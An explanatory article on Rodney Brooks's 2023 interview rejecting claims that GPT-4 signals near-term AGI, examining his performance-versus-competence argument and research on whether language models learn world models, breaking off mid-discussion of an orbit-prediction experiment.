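# Rodney Brooks's "Just Calm Down About GPT-4 Already" and the AGI claims it rejected

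## What Brooks said in May 2023 and which claims he was answering

"Just Calm Down About GPT-4 Already" is an interview with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, published in May 2023 by IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It is mostly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text and usually get further training to follow instructions. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most discussed LLM, two months earlier. Brooks disagreed with people who took it as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do intellectual work across as wide a range as a person, was close.

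Glenn Zorpette of Spectrum spoke to Brooks at a summit where Brooks received the 2023 IEEE Founders Medal. *Rodney Brooks Talks about AI* (2023) reprinted an extract in which Zorpette lists four questions: whether LLMs would lead to AGI in the foreseeable future, whether the companies selling them would ever justify their valuations, when fully self-driving cars would arrive, and where the opportunities lay in warehouse robotics. Zorpette put the first as a guess at Brooks's view, that the arrival of GPT-4 did not mean AGI would be possible "within a decade or so". Brooks replied that this was exactly right. The figure of a decade therefore came from Zorpette, and Brooks denied only that LLMs make AGI possible by then, which leaves open whether something else might.

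Brooks had spent some four decades working on machines that act in the physical world. In the 1980s he became known for behaviour-based robots, which link sensing to action through layers of simple behaviours, without a detailed internal map. According to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, he got the idea from insects, which had little brainpower but were far more capable than his robots. He directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and its successor from 1997 to 2007, according to his biography on MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*. He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, then Rethink Robotics, and then Robust.AI, which in 2023 was developing robots for medium-size warehouses.

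### What GPT-4 was

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token a little more probable. The procedure repeats this an enormous number of times. In use, the model starts with the user's text, picks one of the more likely next tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. The pick is partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

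OpenAI released GPT-4, which accepted images as well as text, on March 14, 2023. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. This was the most publicized result, according to *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. People also preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts, a figure that *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023) repeats. GPT-4 also made large gains on standard benchmarks of general knowledge and programming.

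OpenAI was fairly frank about GPT-4's limits. It said the model was "not fully reliable", could "hallucinate" (make up facts), could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and did not learn from experience. But the company also withheld a good deal, including the number of parameters.

### The claims of that spring

The boldest claim about GPT-4 came from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", published in March 2023 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, described experiments with an early version of the model. The researchers gave it tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology, many of them newly invented so that it could not simply have memorised the answers. They argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete AGI because it came close to human level on many unrelated tasks, whereas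 earlier AI systems had each excelled at only one. They acknowledged that it was poor at planning ahead.

*Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* objected that researchers outside Microsoft and OpenAI could not repeat the experiments, because they had neither the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested nor the data OpenAI trained it on. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises a more philosophical worry, that GPT-4 resembles a thought experiment come to life and puts the link between intelligence and behaviour in question. Brooks would say something close to this in less guarded language.

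Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Harari backed it (McKibben, *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*), as did Bengio (2023), one of the founders of modern neural-network research. The letter cited the Microsoft paper for its claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". It also argued that the laboratories were racing each other to build stronger systems and that nobody could reliably predict or control the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, said in Time that the request was too mild, according to Zvi's weekly AI news roundup, *AI #5*.

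Then, at the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had done much of the early work on neural networks and had long thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind because of how LLMs learn. An LLM has far fewer connections than a human brain but far more general knowledge, which suggested to him that its learning method might be better than the brain's. Identical copies of a digital model can also instantly share what each has learned, which people cannot do.

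Spectrum also collected the positions of 22 AI experts, who were divided. According to The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI*, eight believed that LLMs could lead to AGI and four believed that AGI could lead to catastrophe.

Brooks named none of these opponents in the answers that the press and bloggers quoted, and his arguments do not apply equally to all of them. If he was right that good performance on many tasks is poor evidence of general ability in a machine, then the Microsoft paper's case was weak, and the letter could not rely on it for support. His points about test results do not answer Hinton's case, which depended on how digital networks learn and share knowledge.

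### What Brooks answered

Brooks opened with a joke about asking GPT-3.5 about himself, saying it had correctly predicted that he was sceptical of it. He then conceded that LLMs were "a little surprising". His explanation was that much of human language must be rote, since otherwise it could not be collapsed into a set of parameters. But the network may instead have had to learn something richer than rote patterns to do so well, and Brooks gave no reason in this answer for preferring his explanation.

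Brooks's main argument was that people mistake performance for competence, an error he had already listed among the "seven deadly sins" of AI prediction in a 2017 essay. Performance is what a system does on a particular task, and competence is the wider set of related abilities that the same performance would imply in a person. For example, someone who can say that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can also be trusted to know that a Frisbee is not food. People make this kind of inference about each other quickly and well, but Brooks thought it fails when they apply it to AI systems.

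Asked whether this technology might become AGI, Brooks said no, "because it doesn't have any underlying model of the world". He added, as quoted in Tangermann's *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize*, that an LLM also has no connection to the world, only "correlation between language", and so is good at producing what an answer should sound like. Brooks's best-known robots also lacked a detailed internal model, but they had sensors and motors and could consult the world directly. A text-only system cannot, so Brooks probably considered the missing connection the more serious defect.

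As evidence, Brooks described his own experience of using an LLM for some "arcane" coding. It answered every question with complete confidence, but half the time it was completely wrong. He would spend two or three hours following a hint, report that it had not worked, and get a different suggestion. He said this was not intelligence: "It's looking it up." Elsewhere in the same interview, though, he warned that an LLM is "not a database" and "just makes up stuff that sounds good", according to WTXL's *Researcher Rodney Brooks says current AI is overrated*. These two descriptions do not fit together well, because a system that looked things up would not invent them. The second is closer to how next-word prediction works.

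Brooks said that LLMs would "probably not" lead to anything that justified the billions investors had put in, and that they required enormously expensive computing. He did see a use for them if developers could "box" them in, by which he meant restricting what a model can say or do so that people can rely on it. He thought a boxed-in model would still handle language much better than any earlier software. He allowed that later versions might end up somewhere interesting, "but not AGI".

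Zorpette asked about "level 5" cars, which can drive themselves anywhere a person could, with nobody ready to take over. Brooks saw self-driving cars as a continuing example of forecasts gone wrong. Two months earlier, he had written that car executives' predicted dates for level 4, in which a car drives itself only under set conditions, were already off by three to five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported a later scorecard in which he compared the over-confidence about self-driving in the late 2010s with the talk in 2023 of ChatGPT as a step to AGI.

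Brooks used warehouses to show how limited automation still was. Amazon had disrupted its market with robots, but 80% of warehouses in the United States had no automation. He also doubted predictions about office work. A government report he was reviewing said that lawyers would disappear within ten years, and he traced the claim to a single English barrister who, he said, knew nothing about AI.

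### The essay behind the interview

Brooks had said most of this before. On January 1, 2023, he told readers of his blog to calm down about LLMs, and in late March, about a week after GPT-4 came out, he set out his reasons at length in an essay, *What Will Transformers Transform?* The title refers to the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-4. The essay gives the interview's arguments more fully and carefully.

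Brooks first argues that "AGI" is a marketing label for what "AI" meant for fifty years, since the researchers who proposed the first AI workshop in 1955 already wanted general intelligence. He then gives examples of ChatGPT's failures. In one, an economist told ChatGPT that a table did not fit in a car "because it was too small", and asked what was too small. ChatGPT said the table was, then agreed that a smaller car might help. Brooks argues that no person who could write as fluently as ChatGPT would make this mistake. In another, Brooks was moving a 30-year-old software system to a newer kind of Macintosh, and ChatGPT gave him a clear explanation that was entirely correct for the old kind but not the new one.

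Brooks read OpenAI's own documents closely and used them to support his argument. In them, the company admitted that GPT-4 still made up facts and "doubled down" on errors, often more convincingly than earlier models did. Brooks called this "pretty damning". Six months of work by a large team had not removed the problem, and he expected a long tail of rare cases to frustrate OpenAI, as it had frustrated the makers of self-driving cars.

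The essay is more generous to LLMs than the interview's headline suggests. Brooks argues that successful AI nearly always has a person in the loop to check, correct or complete its work. Translation software works because readers make allowances for its mistakes. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described asking an early GPT model which software libraries to use, and a roughly right answer was enough because he could do the rest himself. Brooks wrote that unreliable advice is better than none when a capable person is in charge, but he expected the results to be "completely bad" without one. He also thought connecting an LLM to a robot would be bad, because the model's words aren't connected to real objects.

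Brooks also gave a long list of technologies that had once seemed to signal the arrival of human-level AI, from the search algorithms of the 1960s to the chess computer Deep Blue, and he remembered the excitement over each. He drew on Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He had been right to discount the hype every previous time, but to his credit he asked whether he was now "just pattern matching". He wrote that perhaps he was, and that time would tell.

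Brooks's essay argues against hype but has one clear lapse. It gives GPT-4 "a reported 100 trillion" parameters, about 571 times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI had published no figure, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* mentions a rumour of well over one trillion. His conclusion does not depend on the number, since he held that no LLM would produce original work by itself, however large it grew.

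### How people received it

Mendes (2023), in *Interesting read*, linked to the interview on May 21, and within days it had reached technology sites, personal blogs, forums and local American television. Much of the coverage was cruder than the interview. Tangermann's headline at Futurism called ChatGPT "way stupider" than people realise, although Brooks had complained that people misjudge what kind of thing it is. Das (2023), in *StupidGPT*, put reworded versions of his sentences in quotation marks.

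The most thoughtful response was *Performance and Competence*, by a teacher of academic writing. The teacher got ChatGPT to write a paragraph on a theory of organisations, then a story to illustrate it, then a first-person account of the fieldwork behind the story, though no fieldwork had taken place. Such work would once have shown that a student had read the source and could apply it. The teacher accepted Brooks's distinction between performance and competence and decided to judge students only on what they wrote offline.

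No prominent advocate of scaling (improving models through more computation, data and parameters) or prominent writer on AI risk seems to have answered the interview directly. *Computational linguist Bob Carpenter says LLMs are intelligent. Here's why* (2023) was the nearest thing to a rebuttal, and it appeared the same week without mentioning Brooks. Carpenter argued that language is about the world, so a system ignorant of the world could not use it as well as ChatGPT does. On this view, the model has learned how the world works because it needs that knowledge to predict text. Carpenter was impatient with people who thought it pasted together search results. He conceded that it lacked long-term memory and lost track in long chains of logic, but he saw these as limits on a form of general intelligence, while Brooks would have seen them as evidence that it had no general intelligence.

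## Whether performance shows competence

Brooks's complaint about GPT-4 depends on his distinction between performance on one task and the wider competence that performance would imply in a person. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the same two terms famous in the 1960s but defined them differently. To him, competence is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance is what the speaker actually says, including slips caused by tiredness, distraction or a short memory. Performance in this sense often makes speakers look less able than they are, whereas Brooks worried that a machine's performance would lead people to overestimate its competence.

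### From chess to Frisbee

Brooks had been making this point since at least 2015, when Edge, a website for essays by scientists, asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. His response, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), began with chess. By then, dozens of programs that ran on a laptop had higher ratings than any human player had ever reached. They searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions. Such a program could not explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with worse options, and it could teach a person only by playing against them. Brooks concluded that better play had brought computers no closer to competence at chess.

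His other example was photo captioning, which neural networks had recently become good at. One had correctly labelled a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. Brooks pointed out that the network had not learned how the parts of a baby fit together. It could label a "grotesque collage" of body parts as a baby, a mistake no person would make, and it was useless for telling a robot where to reach to change a diaper.

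Brooks's argument is strongest when it concerns abilities that anyone can test, such as whether a program can explain its moves or tell a collage from a baby. He also wrote that a chess program does not know it is playing something called chess, and it is much less clear what observation would show whether that is true.

Brooks (2017) gave everyday examples of how people use one performance to guess what else a person can do. A tourist who gets sensible directions from a stranger will then ask how to pay on the bus. A customer who asks a shop employee for an electrical fitting and is sent to the garden tools will ask someone else about bathroom fixtures. Likewise, someone who can caption the Frisbee photograph can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw it and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption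 but could not answer any questions.

### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a person succeeds at a task, this is good evidence that the person has certain related abilities.
2. It is good evidence because human abilities come in familiar clusters.
3. The abilities of AI systems cluster differently.
4. So when an AI system succeeds at the same task, this is not good evidence that it has the related abilities.

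In an invented example, a group of 1,000 people includes small children and people who have never seen Frisbee played, and half of the group can answer the questions about the game. The photograph is described correctly by 475 of the 500 who can answer the questions and by 25 of the 500 who cannot. So 475 of the 500 correct descriptions, or 95%, come from people with the wider knowledge.

Now suppose again that half can answer the questions, this time out of 1,000 AI systems. Of those 500, 400 describe the photograph correctly. So do 300 of the other 500, because they have learned to match captions to images without learning much else about the game. Only 400 of the 700 systems that describe the photograph correctly, or 57%, now have the wider knowledge.

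In general, if S is success at the task and C is the wider competence, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(C | S) = P(S | C) P(C) / [P(S | C) P(C) + P(S | not C) P(not C)]

Performance is weaker evidence of competence in the machines because they were more likely to succeed without the wider competence. That probability, P(S | not C), was 5% for the people and 60% for the machines. The chess programs Brooks describes are the extreme case, since all of them played well and none could teach.

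The premises about people seem sound as rules of thumb. Brooks allowed for exceptions, noting that prejudice distorts people's estimates of each other and that a North American who can drive an automatic car may be unable to drive a manual one. *Cognitive Dark Matter*, a 2026 paper on what AI systems lack, adds that competent adults can often compensate for their weak spots, as when a student works harder after a bad mark. This helps explain why we can infer so much about a person from one good performance.

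### How people judge AI systems

In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks also says that people watching an AI system immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and that the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype* quotes a later essay in which he blames fluent language in particular, because people assume that a system so good with words must reason like a person and be able to do any white-collar job.

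The most direct test is a survey reported in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024). The researchers asked people to estimate how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed each person an LLM's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

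For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs likely to produce a change. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates, and used its predictions to work out where people would trust each of eight LLMs.

The results depended on how cautious people were. If they used an LLM whenever they thought it more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 came first of the eight models, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. If they required 99% confidence, as they might for medical advice, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379. GPT-4 could answer more questions than the smaller models, but its good answers led people to expect success where it would fail. Another model, Llama-2, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then got a sum wrong.

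GPT-4's last place matters less than it might seem to, because even the best model at that threshold scored only 0.392, and BERT was used in place of real users. The survey supports Brooks's view that people generalise in an orderly way that can mislead them about LLMs. But respondents generalised much less freely than he suggests, and usually did not think one answer was evidence about another.

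Other experiments find the same kind of error. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI system that is good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the decisions GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, would make on a user's behalf. Their predictions were much closer to what people choose than to what GPT-4o chose.

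Familiarity with AI may weaken the habit. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compared errors on hard tasks, which people expect, with unexpected errors on easy ones. In an exploratory analysis, the difference mattered mainly for participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI.

### Whether AI abilities cluster differently

The Frisbee example no longer shows a gap between performance and competence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, takes images as well as text, according to *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a page by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. Such a model can describe the photograph and answer Brooks's questions about it. It would need a forecast to say whether today's weather suits a game, but so would a person. ChatGPT could already explain why nobody should eat a Frisbee when Brooks retold the example in May 2023,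 so the example was dated even then.

This matters because Brooks had a stronger version of the premise in mind. In 2017 he called AI systems "incredibly narrow", and in his *Three Laws* he still wrote that their competence "tends to be very narrow". That was true of a program that could only label images, but it poorly describes a model that can also discuss the image, write software and answer questions about law. The argument needs only the weaker claim that an LLM's abilities are broad but uneven, in ways that people do not expect.

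Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, made the weaker claim precise enough to test. They start from the fact that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the error. They call a minimal set of such questions a keystone, and a person who answers all of them correctly must have interpreted the concept correctly. But an LLM might interpret the concept in a way that no person would, answer the entire keystone correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the Russian villages that were supposedly just façades. Brooks meant something very close to this, with correct answers to the keystone as the performance and correct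 use of the concept everywhere else as the competence.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they misjudged whether an example fitted it a little over a quarter of the time, when guessing would be wrong half the time. They also failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40% when asked to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, failed to write a verse that followed it, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

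These figures probably overstate the difference from people. The researchers judged from examples that a person who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they did not give the same tasks to a human comparison group. Their judgment is convincing for the rhyme but less so for a Shakespearean sonnet, which many people could define but few could write.

The models also varied widely. When the researchers asked each model whether its own examples were correct, GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, but o3-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. Not all LLMs, therefore, share this fault. All of the models date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

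AI systems have become much more capable, but their performance is still uneven. The usual word for this is now "jagged", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses for AI systems that do well on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the agents' performance as still uneven.

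Such unevenness alone does not show that AI abilities cluster in an unhuman way, because some tasks are harder than others and people also do better at some than at others. Better evidence comes from tasks that look alike to a person. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI greatly improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, though some clever people also fit that description.

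There is also evidence that AI systems have their own clusters of abilities. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the first two places in tests as different as physics reasoning, factual knowledge and building interactive 3D scenes. So a model that beats its rivals at one of these will probably beat them at the others. There are exceptions, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model that scored higher than its predecessor overall but lower on coding. Still, Brooks's argument rules out only inferences based on how abilities go together in humans. People who learned how abilities go together in LLMs could make better guesses than people who rely on their experience of humans.

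### Guessing, and "half the time"

People who know a lot about a subject usually have some sense of what they do not know. This link is weak in some LLMs. In the same tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual knowledge, yet it had a "hallucination rate" of 59%, meaning that of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and declined to answer or otherwise held back on the rest.

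The figure sounds like Brooks's remark that an LLM was completely wrong "half the time", but he was talking about the share of all the answers he got. Suppose, to use another invented number, that a model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it would guess wrongly on about 12 of the other 20 and decline the remaining 8. About 12 of its 92 answers, or 13%, would then be wrong. At the same hallucination rate, half of its answers would be wrong only if it got about 37 questions in 100 right.

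The questions also differ. Brooks was describing his impression of a few obscure coding problems. The test consists of 3,000 factual questions, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which removed those that models had largely mastered in October, so the test is harder than most everyday use.

The hallucination rate also varies too much to be a fixed property of LLMs. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Developers can evidently do a lot to reduce confident guessing, which Brooks treated as typical of the technology.

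### What a success or a failure can show

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that a machine's success is weak evidence of wider ability, not that the wider ability is missing. In the invented example, a correct description raised the chance that an AI system could answer the questions only slightly, from 50% to 57%, but it did raise it. GPT-4's bar exam result was therefore not good grounds for concluding that it could practise law, and it gave no support to the conclusion that it could not.

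Weak evidence can also add up. In the example, each success multiplies the odds of wider competence by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. Ten independent successes would multiply them by nearly 18, raising a 50% chance to about 95%. The Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 relied on something like this when they tested it on many unrelated tasks. But if a model passes all ten tests because its training text contained similar problems, the successes are not independent, and together they may be little stronger as evidence than one. Mancoridis and colleagues found a hint of this. When they also required a model to apply a concept correctly several times before crediting it with understanding, its later answers improved only modestly. Those questions were all about one concept, though, so the successes were especially likely to share a cause, and the result does not settle how much a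 wide range of tests can show.

The other main objection is that failures are weak evidence too. In the example, 25 of the 500 people who could not describe the photograph (5%) knew about Frisbee anyway, compared with 100 of the 300 AI systems that could not describe it (33%). Failing to describe the photograph is therefore strong evidence that a person doesn't know about Frisbee, but much weaker evidence that an AI system doesn't. Brooks's customer in the hardware store infers a lack of competence from a single wrong answer, but Brooks warned only against applying to machines the inference we make from a person's success. People may be especially prone to the inference from failure. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, the average predicted chance that someone would change their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

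The psychologist Chaz Firestone made the objection in a 2020 paper on comparisons between humans and machines, using "competence" in a sense closer to Chomsky's. A machine, like a person, can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. For example, tiny changes to an image may make a neural network misclassify it while people notice nothing, partly because human eyes are too coarse to register the changes, so the two are not really doing the same task. Firestone recommended making the conditions comparable before drawing conclusions about what either can do.

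In March 2023, Brooks presented ChatGPT's answers about a table and a car as an example of "complete lack of spatial reasoning". But the question is odd, since people normally complain that the table is too big, not that the car is too small, and ChatGPT may have matched it to the more familiar complaint. Its second answer absurdly recommended a smaller car, but it also said that the car should have enough space for the table, which looks more like confusion than a complete absence of spatial knowledge.

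A better test would ask the question in a hundred versions, with other objects, sizes and wordings. If the model got nearly all of them right, the original mistake would count as a lapse. If it got most of them wrong, Brooks's diagnosis would be much more plausible. Such mistakes better support his argument that a capable person should check an LLM's work, because mistakes that are hard to predict are reason enough to check, whatever causes them.

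## Whether a language model has a model of the world

When Brooks said that GPT-4 had no "underlying model of the world", only "correlation between language", he ran together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- An LLM represents nothing beyond the statistics of words.
- Its words are not grounded, meaning that nothing connects them to the things they stand for.
- Without grounding, it cannot understand.

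Researchers can test the claim about word statistics by looking inside a network. Whether a system's words are grounded depends on its training and on any sensors and motors it has. Grounding is separate from having an internal map, since a simple robot can be grounded with no map at all and an LLM could contain an accurate map of Paris but not be grounded. The claim about understanding is philosophical, and Brooks later became unsure how to defend it.

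### Klingon and soda cans

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can get their meaning from anything except more symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named the problem in 1990, compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. People don't have to rely only on definitions because they have seen and handled some of the things that words stand for.

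Brooks thought that an LLM never connects its words to the things they refer to, a problem known as symbol grounding. In his March 2023 essay, he wrote that a robot taking orders from GPT would be like a person hearing Klingon, the alien language in Star Trek, with only the sounds to work from. The comparison fits a robot whose makers haven't linked words to movements, but an engineer can make "stop" halt the motors, and training might do the same for many more words. Brooks said in an aside that he had doubts about whether symbol grounding was the right way to think about the matter, but he called it good enough for this argument.

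Brooks's complaint about a missing world model looks odd beside his early robotics papers. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) attacked the standard approach of the time, in which a perception system gave a central reasoning program a symbolic description of the world. He wrote that the world "is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, and that a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

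Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its laser system found a can and lined the robot up with it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to search when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped moving, and the hand closed when something broke a beam between its fingers. Because Herbert did not predict what would happen next, a person could hand it a can.

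The two positions are consistent if a system needs either a model of the world or access to the world itself, since Herbert had access and a text-only LLM has neither. But in that case, the LLM's lack of a model matters only because it also lacks access.

Brooks also never rejected all internal models. Another robot, Toto, built a map from landmarks and tracked its position on it, although the map was spread across many small processes. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he called representation the wrong unit for building "the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems". *Brooks: Intelligence without Representation*, a page of notes from the University at Buffalo, suggests that this may allow for representation in language, reasoning and memory, which are much of what people want from an LLM.

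Another argument Brooks made in 1990 has held up less well. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that sense and move, and very little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. Brooks inferred that language and reasoning are "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available", and he dismissed typed input and output as of no further interest. LLMs became fluent without first learning to sense or move. But they learned from text written by people with bodies, so Brooks could still be right about how language first arose.

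### What counts as a world model

Brooks did not define "model of the world" in 2023. In his January 2026 scorecard, he complained that people talking about world models all understood the term differently, each in a way that suited them. He thought it reasonable to want such models for LLMs, software agents and robots. But he called it "just wacky" to spend tens of millions of dollars learning one from agents playing video games, because a game already contains a coded model of its geometry and physics that anyone with the source code can read. This is a good objection to copying the model inside one game, but it is weaker if training on many games produces something more general than any of them contains.

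O'Brien (2026) reports in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* that Fei-Fei Li of the start-up World Labs, a leading advocate of world models, calls the term one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". Yann LeCun, another leading advocate, left Meta to found a company in this field. He uses the term for whatever lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions. Li says that LLMs learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn the statistical structure of space and time. If Li is right, both learn from correlations, so learning from correlations cannot disqualify an LLM from having a model of the world.

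*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model precisely enough to test for one. Under this definition, a world model is a set of possible states and a rule, φ, that maps each input x to a state φ(x). In a board game, x might be a list of moves and φ(x) the resulting position. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, a system that uses this world model should answer any question about the position the same way for both.

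### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and capture lines of opposing discs by trapping them between two of their own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT-style network trained on lists of moves, without being told the rules or shown a board. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so it had no strategy to learn, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

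To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained a probe, a second small network that predicts what is on each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% when they used an untrained Othello network. This showed that the information was there, but not that the network used it. To test that, the researchers altered the activity so that it represented a slightly different board. The network's predictions changed to suit the altered board, which showed that it used the information. Measured against that board, the average number of errors fell from about 2.7 to about 0.1.

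In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board.

The network had a world model in the sense that it represented the current position in a game of Othello. So next-token training can produce more than word statistics. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves contains everything needed to work out the board, and text about the real world is never that complete.

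The network's representation of the board may also be less useful than it sounds. Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks on small new tasks that depended on the position. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers had a network predict the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still got the legal moves right. The transformer gave the same answer for two sequences of moves that led to the same board about 70% of the time, whether or not it had been trained on Othello games. The network seems to have learned roughly as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

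### The taxi driver's map

A street map is a harder case. Keyon Vafa and other researchers trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns, and the network had to predict the next turn. The world model here is the street map and the taxi's place on it. The best network, which learned from random routes, chose a legal turn 99% of the time.

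The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by the network's routes. They kept every intersection in its true place and used real streets wherever they could, but they still had to add streets with physically impossible orientations. A few errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. The network also did much worse when they forced the taxi to make detours. They concluded that the network was far from having learned the true map.

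Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network's internal activity and found a "highly faithful internal map". They could read the taxi's position from it with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They could also change the network's representation to place the taxi at an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network then made the correct final turn in at least one case.

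The network represented the streets less clearly. When the researchers inserted an intersection into the network's activity and gave the network a legal turn, the representation of the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. They also found that the network encoded the direction of the destination. When they removed this encoding, the network still made legal turns but had much more trouble reaching distant destinations.

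The impossible streets appeared because the network sometimes represented the wrong position. It represents 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can dominate. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. The training rides began 9 moves from the destination, but half of the test rides began at least 32 moves away. The network still completed 81% of the test trips and made an illegal turn on only 8.5% of rides. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position or removed the interference from other patterns, illegal turns became much less likely.

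This is the best evidence so far against Brooks's claim about word statistics, because it overturns one of the results that had seemed to support the claim most strongly. However, a good map is not much use to a taxi driver who still gets lost. Beckmann and colleagues recommend asking how, and how reliably, a network models its world, rather than whether it has a world model.

### Kepler without Newton

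Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network that learns to predict accurately also learns the laws behind what it predicts. They simulated planets orbiting stars and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions. It predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The world model here was the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine what happens next under Newton's laws.

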